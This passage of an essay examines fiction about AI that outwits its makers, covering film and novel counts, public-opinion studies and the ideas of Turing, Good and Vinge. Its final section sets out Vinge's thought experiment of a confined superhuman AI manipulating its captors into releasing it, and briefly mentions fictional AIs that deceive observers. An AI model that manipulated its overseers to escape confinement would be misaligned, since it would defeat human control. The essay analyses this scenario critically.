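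The newsletter gives no figure for how often the model classified films correctly. Even if every classification is right, the result is compatible with Maynard's, because a villain can lose and leave the world no worse than before. Many of these villains are also not superior minds, since a robot that is merely strong and violent counts as a foe just as HAL does.

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), Peiro, Loup and Aroles studied the language of film plots instead. They found 113 films by searching IMDb for keywords about robots and AI, then used software to group passages from 565 pages of synopses by the words they share. The largest of the six groups, which they named "antagonist", has 27% of the classified text. The next largest, "support", has 22% and comes mainly from synopses of *Star Wars* films, in which robots fight alongside the heroes.

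These are shares of text, not of films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short synopsis. The search also included *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's life. The antagonist group consists largely of the *Terminator* films, and its typical words include "door", "gun", "truck" and "shoot". *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *2001* are in the "institution" group, with words such as "computer", "president" and "military". This is the smallest of the six groups, with about 8% of the text. *The Matrix* dominates another small group. Films about outwitting a machine therefore differ, at least in vocabulary, from films about shooting one, which account for much more of the text.

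### Types of machine and types of fear

Films are only part of science fiction. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked mostly with novels. Six critics and a writer from the professional association of Japanese science fiction writers helped them to choose 115 fictional AIs, of which 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Two experts scored the AIs on traits such as friendliness, consciousness, learning and connection to networks. The researchers then used a statistical method to group the AIs with similar scores, and found four types:

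- **Human** (46 AIs): characters that look and talk like people, such as Asimov's robots.
- **Buddy** (26): conscious machines that work with people but do not look like them, such as a talking car or an intelligent aircraft.
- **Infrastructure** (25): networked systems that run facilities or whole societies.
- **Machine** (18): inflexible devices with little language or awareness.

Skynet belongs to the infrastructure type, the closest to the superior adversary. These AIs have the highest average scores for versatility, learning and connection to networks. Yet their average friendliness score is 0.82 out of 1, almost the same as the human type's. The buddy type, which includes HAL, has the lowest, at 0.56, although the differences in friendliness between the types are not statistically significant. Very capable machines in this collection are therefore usually friendly, and Skynet is an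 exception.

However, the collection cannot show how common any type is, because the experts were looking for variety. They kept only the original when several AIs were alike, so a hundred imitations of Skynet would have counted as one. The method also affects the dates. The infrastructure AIs in the collection all date from 1970 or later, but D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, an obvious candidate, in 1966.

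In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. They classified the ideas in these works, rather than the machines, into four pairs, each a hope and the fear that goes with it.

| Hope | Corresponding fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI will give people much longer lives | Inhumanity: they will lose their identity in the process |
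| Ease: AI will free people from work | Obsolescence: nobody will need them |
| Gratification: AI will fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people will no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI will give its owners power over others | Uprising: it will turn against them |

Cave and Dihal think control connects each hope to its fear. *Colossus* illustrates the last pair well. The computer is useful to the American government because it controls nuclear weapons, and that control also allows it to take over. The other three fears do not require a hostile machine. Williamson's humanoids, for example, make people useless while trying to look after them.

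Uprising is one of the four fears, but the list doesn't show how many stories belong to each. The category is also broader than the contest of wits, since it includes the robots of *R.U.R.* as well as machines that win by thinking.

### Counting viewers

A list of films gives each one the same weight, whether ten thousand people saw it or a hundred million. Maynard points out that a Hollywood blockbuster about a dystopian AI probably has far more influence than a small independent film, but leaves an analysis of influence for later.

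A count of films gives equal weight to films with very different box-office takings. The Numbers' *"Artificial Intelligence" Movies* gives takings for six films that opened between September 2023 and October 2025, which together took about $886 million worldwide. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* took $591 million, two-thirds of the total, while the horror film *Afraid* took $9 million. *Ex Machina*, which critics and researchers often discuss, took $38 million in cinemas, about a fifteenth as much as *The Final Reckoning*.

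Whether weighting films by audience makes the hostile machine more prominent depends on which films count as AI films. The Numbers also applies its AI label to *Iron Man 3*, in which the hero's AI is a loyal assistant. That film took $1.2 billion, well over the combined takings of *Ex Machina* and the two most recent *Terminator* films. Peiro and colleagues also note that the *Star Wars* films, with their helpful robots, did very well at the box office. If such films are included, huge audiences have watched friendly AI. Counting only films in which AI is central to the plot would exclude most of them and make the hostile machine look more dominant.

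The labels are not reliable either. The AI list includes a 2025 film called *Dracula* but leaves out *Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which the Entity first appears. Box-office takings also don't count viewers who saw a film on television or at home, which matters a great deal for a film as old as *2001*.

IMDb votes include those of some of these later viewers. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) covers nine AI films with at least 200,000 votes each and finds that the live-action classics among them tend to be dystopian and pessimistic about technology. Nine films can only illustrate the pattern. A better study would take the AI films and programmes with the most votes from each decade, as The Pudding (2024), an online magazine of visual essays, did for science fiction in general with the top 200 from each decade since the 1950s. Even that sample would favour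 old films that became classics, because people who vote today can only vote for those they have heard of.

This may explain why people who write about AI films often describe the hostile machine as the norm. Pintér writes in his review of the research that science fiction offers almost nothing but negative futures, with *Star Trek* the one clear exception in the mainstream. In USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Evil AI @ The Movies*, an AI researcher complains of a "continual stream" of films that show AI as a threat. Western Sydney University's *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN*, an opinion article, makes the narrower claim that evil robots are the kind that have most gripped audiences. That is probably true, and it is compatible with about half of film AIs being harmless. A University of Edinburgh catalogue of AI characters in films lists the temperament of a librarian in *Aeon Flux* as "helpful,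 obedient, tired", but few people who saw the film will remember him as an example of AI.

### AI and science fiction in the *New York Times*

People also read about AI in the news, where journalists can compare it to fiction. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and mark any hopes and fears it expressed.

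Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period, so the newspaper's portrayal of AI was considerably more favourable than the cinema's. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), a later study of five newspapers, found that business was one of the main subjects of AI coverage, a very different focus from that of films like *The Terminator*.

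Fast and Horvitz measured how strongly each of the subject keywords that the newspaper attaches to its articles was associated with articles about AI in each period of roughly five years. "Science fiction" was associated with AI in every period, most strongly in the early 1990s. Chess became prominent in the late 1990s, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, and driverless vehicles after 2010. But the share of AI articles that dealt with AI in fiction grew over the thirty years. The share could grow even though the keyword association peaked early, because the association measures how distinctive a subject is of AI coverage, not how often it comes up.

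The share of newspaper articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control of it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The newspaper figures are based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if just one of the three workers marked it.

Fast and Horvitz's study shows that the fear of losing control of AI spread, but not where it came from. They use film examples to define the fear ("Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios"), but one of the articles they quote, from 2009, reports that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control over systems doing more and more of society's work. In that case the fear came from scientists, though films may have influenced them too.

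### American stories and others

Most of these counts lean towards American work, and so does what people around the world see. Peiro and colleagues cite industry figures that give American productions 69% of the European film market and 92.5% of the American one. Pintér likewise says that most of the science fiction that shapes lay people's ideas comes from Hollywood. But Hollywood may not be the source of the pessimism. Among the five countries and regions that Maynard compared, which included Britain and Japan, the United States had the lowest share of dystopian AI films.

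The result for Japan is unexpected, because Japan has a reputation, with some basis, for friendly robots. *The Uncanny Valley*, an essay from Red Circle Authors, a publisher of Japanese fiction, identifies the companion robot as a common theme in Japanese robot stories, though it cautions that these stories reveal more about society and human relationships than about Japanese attitudes to technology. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* (2026) describes fictional AIs as supporters, companions and sometimes equal partners, but it covers films, animation, literature and games across cultures, so its findings are not specific to Japan.

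Japanese writers have also imagined superior minds that manipulate people. Osawa and colleagues single out Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, in which AI systems monitor and predict what people do, and humanlike machines influence them through social cues, including gender. Ava manipulates Caleb in a similar way, but *Beatless* shows it happening to a whole society. Almost half of the 115 AIs in Osawa and colleagues' sample come from Japan and almost half from the United States, and the researchers warn that their own Japanese background may have affected the results. Maynard's figure probably rests on only a modest number of Japanese films, since the sample covers 169 films from 31 countries, and classifying a few films differently could change the ranking.

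It is harder to tell how common the hostile, superior AI is in Chinese fiction because these collections include few Chinese stories. The most successful Chinese film on The Numbers' list of AI science fiction, *The Wandering Earth* (2019), took $668 million worldwide, more than *The Final Reckoning*, but less than 1% of that came from the United States. It too has a computer in the tradition of HAL, which runs a space station until an astronaut has to destroy it because it won't let him carry out his plan. An American who has never heard of the film might easily think that only Hollywood uses this plot. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, Nummi (2022) examined just two short stories, by Fei Dao and Xia Jia, which is too few to show what is typical.

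News coverage allows a more direct comparison between the two countries. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The press in both China and the United States followed the match closely, but Chinese coverage was more likely to present the program as unthreatening. Differences in culture, in what Go means in each country, and in journalism may account for this. According to the online magazine Sixth Tone, American reporters investigate the harm that AI systems do and follow lawsuits and regulation closely, whereas Chinese media seldom follow such matters until the authorities have made a decision. The difference in coverage is therefore weak evidence that Chinese readers grew up with less threatening stories about AI.

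## Do these stories make the public more afraid of AI?

Counting hostile machines in films doesn't show how audiences react to them, so researchers have used surveys and experiments. The surveys ask people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI, then check whether the answers are related. Some found a link between science fiction and fear of AI, but one that questioned the same people again after six months found that watching science fiction made no overall difference to their support for AI. The experiments give people something to read or look at and measure whether their opinions change. They show that a short text can change some opinions, but hardly any of them used a whole story.

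Most of this research also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which millions of people began to use an advanced AI system themselves. The public it describes knew AI mainly from news, films and products such as voice assistants.

### Cultivation and framing

Communication researchers have two main theories of how stories might change beliefs. According to cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed by studying American television, people who watch the same kinds of portrayal for years gradually come to think the world is like that. The usual example is violent crime, which is far more common on television than in most viewers' lives, so heavy viewers should overestimate their own risk of it. Gerbner focused on total viewing, but later researchers argued that particular genres matter more. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the more menacing machines people have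 watched, the more menacing real AI will seem to them, even if no single film makes a noticeable difference.

Framing theory is about how people organise a subject in their minds. Sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani defined a frame as "a central organizing idea or story line" that gives events their meaning. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, focus on two frames common in news about technology. The social progress frame presents AI as a tool for solving problems and improving life, while the Pandora's box frame presents it as a danger that may get out of control. Both can fit the same facts. If a computer diagnoses illnesses faster than any doctor, one journalist can write about shorter waiting times and another about doctors who can no longer check its work. The theory predicts that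 a change of frame can change opinions immediately, because people judge a subject by whatever comes most easily to mind.

A contest-of-wits film could influence people through cultivation or framing. Someone who has watched many such films might slowly come to expect deceit from any clever machine. A newspaper might frame hospital software as a threat by printing a picture of Skynet's robots beside an article about it. Researchers can test framing in a single session, but cultivation is too slow for most experiments, so they look for it in surveys.

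### Surveys that link science fiction to fear

In a 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found that people who watched more science fiction tended to be more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. As Pintér describes it, the sample was nationally representative, and respondents rated on a seven-point scale how often they watched science fiction on television and in the cinema. The link was moderately strong, and it remained when Liang and Lee allowed for demographic differences. About 26% of the sample reported a medium or high level of this fear.

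Cultivation would produce this pattern, but so would fearful people choosing films about dangerous machines. An anxious temperament might also lead someone both to fear AI and to like dark films. Researchers can control for age or education because they ask about them, but not for a trait they did not measure. Liang and Lee recorded viewing and fear at the same time, so their survey cannot establish which came first.

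Surveys can also miss a real effect. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Many of those 19% had probably heard of the Terminator anyway. A comparison of heavy and light viewers measures only what extra viewing adds. If the famous films have made almost everyone a little more nervous, the comparison will not show that shared effect.

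In 2013, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked about the science fiction films and series people had seen. The survey included experiments, which they describe on Good Authority, a political science website. They found that the phrase "killer robots" did not make people significantly more opposed to the weapons, although opponents of a ban often accuse campaigners of using it to scare the public. They also asked half the sample about films before asking about weapons, and the other half afterwards. Reminding people of science fiction first made no significant difference to the sample as a whole.

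The two experimental tests therefore found no general effect, but the survey found that the keenest viewers of science fiction, and only they, were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Pintér adds that people who had watched frightening film series such as *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than people who had watched hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. That suggests the content of the stories matters, although people who choose *The Terminator* may differ from *Star Trek* fans in other ways.

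When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons. The researchers conclude that Americans oppose the weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. This is plausible, but people do not always know where their beliefs come from. Someone who objects to a machine deciding whom to kill may have first come across the idea in a film and forgotten where. The study is also about armed machines rather than highly intelligent ones, so its findings apply more to *The Terminator* than to HAL.

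Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca's Italian survey, which Pintér also reviews, found much more fear of AI among people born between 1997 and 2003 than among older people. Sartori and Bocca attribute this partly to dark stories such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. But this age group was also starting work, or about to, when AI seemed likely to change many jobs, so the difference between generations could be due to the stories, worry about jobs, or both.

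### Which ideas about AI worry people

Being outwitted is only one of several fears about AI. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight statements, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories and other writing about AI. The respondents belonged to an online panel that a market research company ran for the BBC. They rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement. Respondents also rated how likely each statement was to come true, and the researchers grouped those scores in the same way.

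| Idea about AI | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

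Uprising is the fear closest to the contest-of-wits plot. It worried 45% of respondents, but more people worried that machines would replace them or that people would come to prefer AI's company to each other's. The statement for uprising, "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", does not mention rebellion, deceit or hostility, so someone could worry about it while imagining an obedient computer that belongs to a ruthless company. The 45% therefore measures concern about machines more powerful than us, whether or not they are hostile.

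The survey asked whether people had heard of each idea "in the media or in conversation", so it did not distinguish films from news, but differences between groups may indicate where people heard the ideas. Men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising idea (48% against 39%), and Cave and colleagues suggest this is because science fiction has long been aimed at boys. People of higher social status were also more likely to have heard of it (47% against 39%), which surprised the researchers because British tabloids often print a picture of the Terminator next to even harmless news about AI. If Cave and colleagues are right about science fiction's audience, fiction has helped to spread the idea that machines may overpower people, though hearing of an idea does not necessarily make a person afraid of it.

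People also disliked some ideas that the researchers had intended as hopes. The gratification statement described AI as a perfect friend, always ready to listen, and nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. Frightening films may not be the main reason for this wariness. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and many of them blamed companies or governments that do not listen to ordinary people. People can reasonably be uneasy about a powerful technology that others control, whether or not they have seen films such as *Colossus*.

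### What people mean when they mention the Terminator

In the British survey, 622 people explained in their own words what AI is, and only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about an abandoned robot boy, perhaps because its title repeats the words of the question. Two named *The Terminator*. A quarter of the 622 mentioned robots, which they could have learned about from films, factories or the news.

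Brewer and colleagues got a different result in March 2020, when they asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Science fiction was named by 203 people, or 11%. Of these, 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet, 15 named *I, Robot* and 10 named HAL or *2001*. A film comes to mind quickly but is of little use for explaining AI to a friend, which the British survey had asked people to do. In an American study by Karim Nader and colleagues, which Pintér reviews, 11% of participants also referred to a fictional AI when they described AI in one word.

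Only some of the American answers expressed fear. About 13% of Brewer and colleagues' respondents used the Pandora's box frame, and 56 people, about 3% of the sample, wrote that AI would take over or end the world. Others in this group mentioned surveillance or lost jobs. Only 1% of respondents both named science fiction and used the Pandora's box frame. But many answers were a single word, and a person who writes only "Terminator" could be expressing fear, joking or naming the first film that came to mind.

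Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger examined this ambiguity in a 2008 study in Britain, using 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. According to Pintér, participants often mentioned science fiction, but as a joke, a criticism or a metaphor, and seldom as a source of facts. A film title gave them a quick way to express beliefs they already held. Scientists who blame public fears on fiction may therefore be taking a figure of speech literally.

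Still, the study was not about AI, and participants in a group discussion may not want to seem gullible. People can also joke about something that worries them. Hughes and Kitzinger's findings are good evidence that people do not simply believe what they see in films, but do not rule out a slower influence.

Nader and colleagues' participants also seem to have accepted some parts of these stories and rejected others. They saw most fictional AIs as both positive and negative, and 56.9% considered *Black Mirror* realistic, more than any other work in the study. The series consists mostly of separate stories about people who misuse technology or suffer from it, and is seldom about a machine that outwits everyone. Many participants thought that AI could replace human workers but could not feel emotions, although fictional AIs often do.

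### The same people six months later

Brewer and colleagues reinterviewed 1,205 of their respondents in September and October 2020. In both surveys, they asked whether people supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. They reversed the scores for the last question and averaged all three into a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). People who answered both surveys averaged 2.57 in spring and 2.66 in autumn.

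The researchers then predicted each person's autumn score from factors including their spring score, how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology, and characteristics such as education, politics and religious attendance. Including the spring score let them test whether viewers' opinions changed differently from other people's, and they found no significant difference. Frequent viewers were also no more or less supportive of AI in the first survey. People who followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive by about a third of a point, compared with those who followed it least.

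Another result counts against the idea that films make people see AI as a threat. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a fictional AI as their first thought, but no more likely to use the Pandora's box frame. People used this frame more often than the social progress frame, whereas in a sample of 114 news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box. Some of the public's gloom must have come from somewhere other than the news, but the amount of science fiction people watched did not explain it.

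Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. The table gives the autumn scores that the researchers' model predicts for people with different habits.

| | Watch science fiction least | Watch science fiction most |
|---|---|---|
| Follow technology news least | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follow technology news most | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Talk about technology least | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talk about technology most | 2.48 | 1.77 |

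Among people who kept up with technology news, science fiction fans were more favourable to AI than people who seldom watched the genre. Among people who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues, fans were much less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news helps fans see menacing machines as exaggerated. They also suggest that menacing machines are better material for conversation than helpful ones, so people may remind each other of the worst examples. They predicted the combined effect of science fiction and news before analysing the data, but they made no prediction about conversation and did not record what people said to each other.

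These combined effects are also small, together explaining less than one additional percentage point of the variation in people's scores, while the rest of the model explains nearly half. The average respondent watched science fiction only a few times a month, so the last column describes relatively few people. The large gap in the bottom row should be tested in a second study before anyone relies on it.

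Brewer and colleagues' survey is better evidence about cause than Liang and Lee's, because an opinion in autumn cannot affect how much a person watched the previous spring. But the two results do not directly contradict each other, because Liang and Lee measured fear, and Brewer and colleagues measured support for developing AI. A person can be afraid of AI and still want public money for research on it, perhaps to make it safer. Six months is also a short time for cultivation. Somebody who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 had 36 years to form an opinion before the first interview, so the study cannot rule out that films had already shaped people's opinions before it began.

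### Pictures, headlines and wording

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher decides who sees what. In 2021 James Bingaman and colleagues, including Brewer, published an experiment in which people read about AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Some also saw pictures of menacing machines, such as Skynet and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film, while others saw friendly helper robots. According to a summary by Brewer and colleagues, support for AI was highest among people who received the social progress text with friendly pictures and lowest among those who received the Pandora's box text with menacing pictures.

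The picture and the text reinforced each other, an effect that framing researchers call resonance. A newspaper that illustrates a warning about AI with a Terminator may therefore make the warning more persuasive. But the experiment tested a still picture, not a story, and measured opinions only shortly after people saw it. The effect might disappear within a week as readers meet competing messages, or build up through repetition.

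Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini came closer to testing the effect of films. Pintér reports that 128 engineering students watched science fiction films, read an article about interaction between humans and robots, and then answered questions. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, and about half expected living with superintelligent machines to increase anxiety in society. But, as Pintér points out, the students did not answer the questions before watching, so they might have given the same answers without the films. Engineering students are also unlikely to be typical of the public.

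A more recent study, published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used non-fiction. It had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes its three experiments. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

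According to Pintér, Isabella Hermann argues that stories about humanoid or self-aware machines distract people from government surveillance, biased AI systems and the exploitation of workers. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, however, could worry about two things at once, at least during a survey. Hermann's argument could still be true of newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. Films might also distract people more than headlines do, since people spend much longer on them.

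The machine in a contest-of-wits story thinks, wants and decides like a person, and critics fear that describing real AI this way will lead people to misunderstand it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes people's views of AI. Between January and May 2026, Americans recruited online read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the participants read versions with human terms, for example that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read versions that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. The comparison covers 718 people who passed a reading test.

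The human terms made little difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there is none. When they combined the data for the two kinds of technology, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other.

To check that a single reading could change anyone's mind at all, the researchers gave another 97 people articles that warned explicitly about the dangers of AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change) and were less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). There was some evidence that they also described a chatbot in more human terms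 than before.

The result for confidence in testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. The second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers even without the reading. But they asked the same question about society both times. The evidence on losing control, the fear closest to the contest-of-wits plot, was inconclusive even among people who had read the warnings. With only 97 readers, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

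Together, the two experiments suggest that a text's claims about AI matter more than whether it uses human terms. Both experiments, however, tested statements that readers could reasonably take as factual. Viewers know that *The Final Reckoning* is fiction, so they might discount what it shows. But a film might also persuade people who would argue with an article. Brewer and colleagues cite the theory of narrative transportation, which holds that people who become absorbed in a story can be influenced by it.

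### American opinion in September 2026

Fear of AI is now common in the United States. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. About two-thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Opinion did not divide sharply by party, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Forty-eight percent of Americans agreed that developers should pause AI development.

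The headline overstates the figures, since someone who sees a moderate chance of disaster may not be terrified. The poll also cannot be compared with the British survey, in which 30% thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people. The two surveys used different questions in different countries, and calling a risk "moderate" takes less conviction than saying that something is likely to happen.

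Warnings from the people who build AI can make the public nervous even without the influence of film, and several came in the weeks around the poll. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Only 26% of those polled thought AI companies' leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

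The newsletter Stat Significant found that AI has been a villain in about half of its film appearances for seventy years. Because that share has hardly changed, it is a poor explanation for any sudden rise in fear. But fiction may have made it easier for people to imagine and understand a warning that a machine might turn on its makers. A single poll cannot separate the effect of the old stories from that of the new warnings.

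People's own experience of AI matters too. In a 2013 study that Pintér reviews, Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues found that science fiction had raised people's expectations of robots and may have caused unconscious fears. When participants met a real robot, they adjusted those expectations and fears to what they saw. Millions of people have now had a similar encounter with chatbots. This may have made films a less important source of ideas about AI, but it has not necessarily made people calmer, because using a chatbot that writes good emails gives them no evidence about what more powerful systems will do.

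### Testing the contest-of-wits plot itself

None of these studies isolates the contest-of-wits plot. Liang and Lee asked about science fiction in general, as did Brewer and colleagues, so neither study distinguished people who watched *Star Trek* from people who watched *The Matrix*. Young and Carpenter asked about particular titles, but they did so to explain opinions about weapons. Bingaman and colleagues used Skynet's image without its story.

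A proper test would randomly assign people to different films. One group could watch a film about a machine that deceives its makers, such as *Ex Machina*, and another a film about an equally capable machine that helps people. A third group would watch a film without AI, to show how much opinions change just from watching a film and answering the same questions again. The researchers would question everyone before the film, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later. Studying cultivation would require following people for years, and Pintér notes that the field lacks such long-term studies.

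Studies of these stories' effects would also need better questions. Most existing surveys ask whether people fear AI or support its development, but the contest-of-wits plot could affect other beliefs. Viewers of *Ex Machina* might conclude that an AI that behaves well under observation could be hiding something, while viewers of *WarGames* might conclude that a clever outsider will persuade the machine to stop in time. The two groups could report the same level of fear but disagree about whether AI systems need to be tested before release.

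## Have these stories shaped what AI researchers expect?

AI researchers watch the same films as everyone else, and several of the people who first argued that AI might escape human control had close ties to science fiction. One wrote novels, and others advised on a film or mentioned a story in their arguments. These links are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that fiction changed what researchers believe. The arguments about losing control of AI rest on other reasons, and hardly anyone has asked working researchers where their expectations come from.

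### Turing and Good

Turing referred to a novel in one of the earliest of these arguments. In a 1951 talk, which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of ideas about AI risk, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. He used the novel to illustrate the outcome, but his reasons for expecting it were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

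The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

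Good then credits science fiction with raising this point, remarking that it is curious how seldom anyone makes it elsewhere and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He next mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be put out of a job. He treats the story as an objection rather than a forecast, and answers that even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself.

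Most of Good's paper is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, and its outlook is hopeful. Roanoke College's page on Good quotes his claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He expected people to need the machine's help, and his paper does not describe anyone having to outwit it.

The weak step in the argument is the pace of improvement. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. An unlimited number of redesigns would then fit into four years. But if better machines are also harder to improve, each redesign might take two years or longer, and there would be no explosion. We can't tell from Good's definition which would happen, or from a story, since its author chooses the pace.

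### The scientists who advised on *2001*

Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on supercomputers for *2001*, according to You On AI's *I. J. Good*, an unsigned online profile. So did Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Clarke acknowledged both men in the novel, in which "Minsky and Good" discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains like HAL's.

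Minsky said in an interview for *HAL's Legacy* that Kubrick showed him a set for the computer covered in coloured labels. Minsky told him that a real machine would probably consist of plain black boxes, since it could identify its own components electronically, and Kubrick had the set rebuilt. But Kubrick would not tell him what HAL was going to do in the film, so on this account the murders came from the storytellers and not from the researchers who helped with the technology.

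So when a later researcher says that HAL shaped their ambitions, part of that influence may be the optimism of 1960s AI researchers. The computer scientist Hector Levesque has, in effect, defined AI as research into getting computers to act like the ones in films. In *AI & SF?*, a post to an email list for humanities scholars, McCarty (2022) wonders whether this is a joke but thinks Levesque is quite serious. Even if he is, the definition concerns what computers should be able to do, and a researcher can want to build a machine that talks like HAL without expecting it to kill anyone.

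### Vinge's locked house

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and won several Hugo Awards for his science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

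Vinge treated the experience of science fiction writers as evidence. He thought they had perhaps felt the effect first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do, and more and more of them had run into "an opaque wall across the future". Their experience shows what writers found hard to imagine, but it is weak evidence of when a superior machine will arrive. Vinge also quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine at length but, oddly for a novelist, left out Good's two sentences praising science fiction.

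The paper comes closest to the contest-of-wits plot in its reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over several years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. Ten years of thought for the prisoner would last about five minutes for the captors.

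Vinge's thought experiment is persuasive about planning time, but it leaves out a difficulty for the prisoner. If a captor takes one minute to reply to a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the answer. The prisoner can spend that time thinking about the captors but can't learn much more about them than they choose to send. Escape also depends on the captors acting on the prisoner's advice. They could always refuse, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine. Vinge's argument is therefore strongest against people who want to confine a machine and also profit from its ideas.

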